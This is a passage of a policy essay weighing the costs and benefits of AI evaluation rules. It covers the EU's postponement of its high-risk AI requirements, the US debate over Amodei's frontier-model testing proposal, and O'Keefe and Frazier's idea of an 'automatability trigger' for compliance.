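The Commission originally wanted the start of the rules to depend on when standards or other support became available. The regulation adopted in July 2026 sets fixed dates instead. Firms can plan around a fixed date more easily, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same problem in 2027.

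The Commission's reasons for delay are stronger for some products than for others. If no outside body exists to examine a maker's face recognition software, the maker may be unable to sell it, and delay is clearly reasonable. The same is true of many medical devices. But providers of software for credit scoring or job applications check their own compliance, so the shortage of assessment bodies hardly affects them. For those systems, the case for delay rests mostly on the missing standards.

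The Commission assumed that compliance would cost 34% more without standards. Suppose a year of compliance costs €100m with standards and €134m without. If the rules prevent €120m of harm a year, it makes sense to wait for standards, because starting early would lose €14m. If they prevent €300m, each year of waiting costs society €166m. Waiting is justified only if the rules prevent between €100m and €134m of harm a year. Below that range they aren't worth having even with standards, and above it they are worth having immediately. The calculation leaves out the cost to firms of redoing early work once standards appear, which might widen the range. It also assumes that the rules prevent as much harm before standards exist as afterwards, which may be optimistic.

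The Commission proposed extending existing relief for small and medium-sized enterprises to somewhat larger companies. These companies could write simpler technical documentation, run a quality management system suited to their size, and receive special consideration when authorities set penalties. Reducing the paperwork and quality system requirements is sensible because they made up most of the forecast cost for a small firm, while testing made up very little.

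Some of the other proposals would make testing easier:

- Providers could process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, with safeguards. Without such data, it is hard to check whether a system works equally well for every group.
- More companies could test products in real-world conditions before sale, or in a "regulatory sandbox", where a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision.
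- An organisation that wants to assess both AI and another type of product could apply once instead of twice, which might help with the shortage of assessment bodies.

The proposal would also have dropped the planned standard format for monitoring products after sale. That would have given firms more flexibility, but it might have made it harder for regulators to compare failures across products.

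The Commission's proposal would leave the scope and main requirements of the high-risk rules unchanged. It would end the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but organisations that use high-risk systems would still have to train their staff.

The Commission received 513 responses to a call for evidence in autumn 2025 and held a separate consultation that drew 106 small and medium-sized firms. It reports widespread support for simpler rules and lower compliance costs, but acknowledges disagreement about some of the more specific measures. These consultations covered a whole package of digital laws, so they are weak evidence of what people thought about postponing the AI rules.

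The main argument against the delay is that it weakens protection. The Commission expected the law's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same because its scope and requirements would not change. That reasoning is poor because a requirement that starts in December 2027 does not help an applicant whom faulty software rejects early that year.

The exemption for models already on sale, which lasts until their design changes significantly, makes this worse. The requirements for the standalone uses now start 16 months later, so a hiring tool that a firm launches during those months may escape them for as long as it stays on sale, unless the firm intends it for public authorities. AI developers update their products often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption sooner, but the exemption also gives firms a reason to avoid large improvements.

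### The American dispute over frontier models

In the United States, the argument is about whether to require testing of the most advanced models at all. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a proposal for federal legislation that sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves without human involvement, and control over the pace of progress across the industry (Amodei, 2026). He opposes stopping AI development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

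Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the parts of the proposal that affect the evaluation burden. A company would have to assess risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for risks from biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release or internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.

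The proposal goes well beyond New York City's hiring law, because someone could act on a bad result. As the worked example showed, a test that a firm would ignore can still be worth a lot to society if someone else can stop the launch. The power to block a launch is therefore probably the most valuable part of the proposal and the part that most needs safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for using that power.

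Waiting may be the most expensive part of evaluation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Going that long without its best research tool could easily cost a leading AI company more than the tests themselves. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and has put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

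David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Fixed costs support Sacks's argument only if small firms have to pay them. Amodei's proposal is for frontier models, so the dispute is largely about where the frontier starts, much as the EU dispute was about the share of high-risk systems. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) reviews how legislators have drawn this line. California's current law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Reaching that threshold cost about $100m when researchers proposed it in 2023. If thorough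 testing costs a few million dollars a year, it would add a few per cent to the budget of a company just above the threshold and nothing to that of a start-up below it.

Customised models can also be exempt. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would initially have covered a modified version of a large model only if the modification used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10m. Few businesses adapting a model for their own customer service would spend close to that much.

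Thresholds have two weaknesses, though. Computing gets cheaper, so smaller companies will eventually cross a fixed threshold unless the law adds a minimum cost in dollars. Newer models also gain some of their ability from computing they use while answering, so the amount used in training is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A high threshold protects start-ups but exempts more of the dangerous models. Safety advocates already worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. If legislators lowered the threshold to include them, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

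Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather have courts hold AI companies liable for harm from their products than have an approval regime. The article also notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

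Liability would work fairly well for small custom models. If a company's invoicing software makes costly mistakes, the customer will notice and can sue, and the company can probably pay. Liability works much less well for frontier models, because developers' limited assets and optimism weaken it most for the risks Amodei wants to test for, such as help with biological weapons. A law could reasonably require testing above a high threshold and rely on liability below it.

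Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to meet by the same date to review compliance.

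The burden is light, and so far the benefit is uncertain. The auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could keep this promise just by signing a contract. The companies can also stop cooperating whenever they choose. Amodei argues that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, so only a law can ensure that everyone complies. His company would probably find it easier to comply with such a law than most of its future competitors would, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. The audits could still be useful if the auditors can see unreleased models and the boards act on what they find.

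### What happens if AI makes compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, think that much of compliance won't stay expensive, though all of these disputes assume it will. They argue that AI agents can do a growing range of work on a computer, and that much of what AI regulation requires is computer work, such as running benchmarks, searching for security flaws, writing transparency reports and keeping up with changes in the law. As agents improve, the cost of meeting a given requirement should fall, so a rule that is too expensive today might be reasonable in a few years.

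O'Keefe and Frazier suggest an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Regulators could instead pass a rule now without a trigger and hope that costs fall. O'Keefe and Frazier consider it risky to count on this, although it has happened before. Complying with a US plan to reduce power station emissions turned out to be much cheaper than expected, largely because renewable energy got cheaper.

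Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports certain AI models without permission. It would apply to models that cost more than $10m to train and that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking for this ability currently relies heavily on human experts, which a small company might not be able to afford. The bill would therefore start one month after the secretary of commerce finds that an automated tool:

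- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models
- misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- is available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
- summarises its analysis clearly enough for people to review it

O'Keefe and Frazier offer the figures only as illustrations. The idea resembles the Commission's plan to wait for standards, but adds a price limit. It would cap costs for every firm, whereas a computing threshold only exempts small ones. Anyone who builds the tool could also expect a market for it.

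The rule could come too late, because AI might be able to help engineer pathogens before it can test for that ability cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk, and also that a criminal could use the testing tool to train a more dangerous model.

The accuracy requirement would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the secretary would need to see it identify 299 of them in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Someone would first have to establish that those models were dangerous, presumably through the expert studies that the tool is supposed to replace. There probably aren't 299 such models in the world. Researchers could make variants of a few, but the variants would resemble one another and so provide less evidence. The secretary could accept weaker proof, since the sample wording allows "reasonable discretion",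 but then the 1% limit would mean little.

The need for human participants is an even bigger obstacle to automation. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that automation won't remove the cost of tasks that need human input, such as having people try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also can't shorten a waiting period that the law sets in months. They expect these remaining costs to be larger than some other enthusiasts for automation do.

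In the Stanford audit, staff spent about 72 of the 115 hours per setting analysing data and asking doctors for their answers. If an AI agent did all of that work, staff time would fall by roughly 63%. The doctors would still have to answer, and the audit would still take many months if the agent had to wait for the same busy people to reply.

For the symptom chatbot, an agent could compare patients' messages with the benchmark, run both through the system and write the report. It could also simulate patients, but that adds the task assumption that real patients behave the same way. Finding out whether people follow the advice would still require real participants, and in the chatbot trial that step mattered most for the hospital's decision. Studies of patients' health take even longer, because researchers have to wait to see who recovers.

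A trigger that covered such studies might never take effect. Legislators would more likely make the mistake of avoiding this by requiring only what AI can test. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend that people who want to speed up automated compliance favour policies that are easier to automate. This is sensible for paperwork, but for evaluation it would favour tests of the model, which are cheap and already get most of the attention, over tests of what people do with it.

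They also suggest that a firm that properly uses an approved compliance tool could receive fewer inspections, or even legal protection against negligence claims. The legal protection seems unwise, because manufacturers of lower-risk medical devices may have become more careful after losing a similar defence. A firm certified by an automated tool would have less reason to look for problems the tool can't detect.

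Automation could still change what counts as proportionate. If an agent can provide the same information at a tenth of the cost, the old method is no longer necessary in Mougan and colleagues' sense, and a regulator should stop demanding it. The savings could pay for more studies with real users. Legislators could also apply the trigger to documents and routine model tests, and set a separate date for outcome studies in the uses where a mistake would do the most harm.
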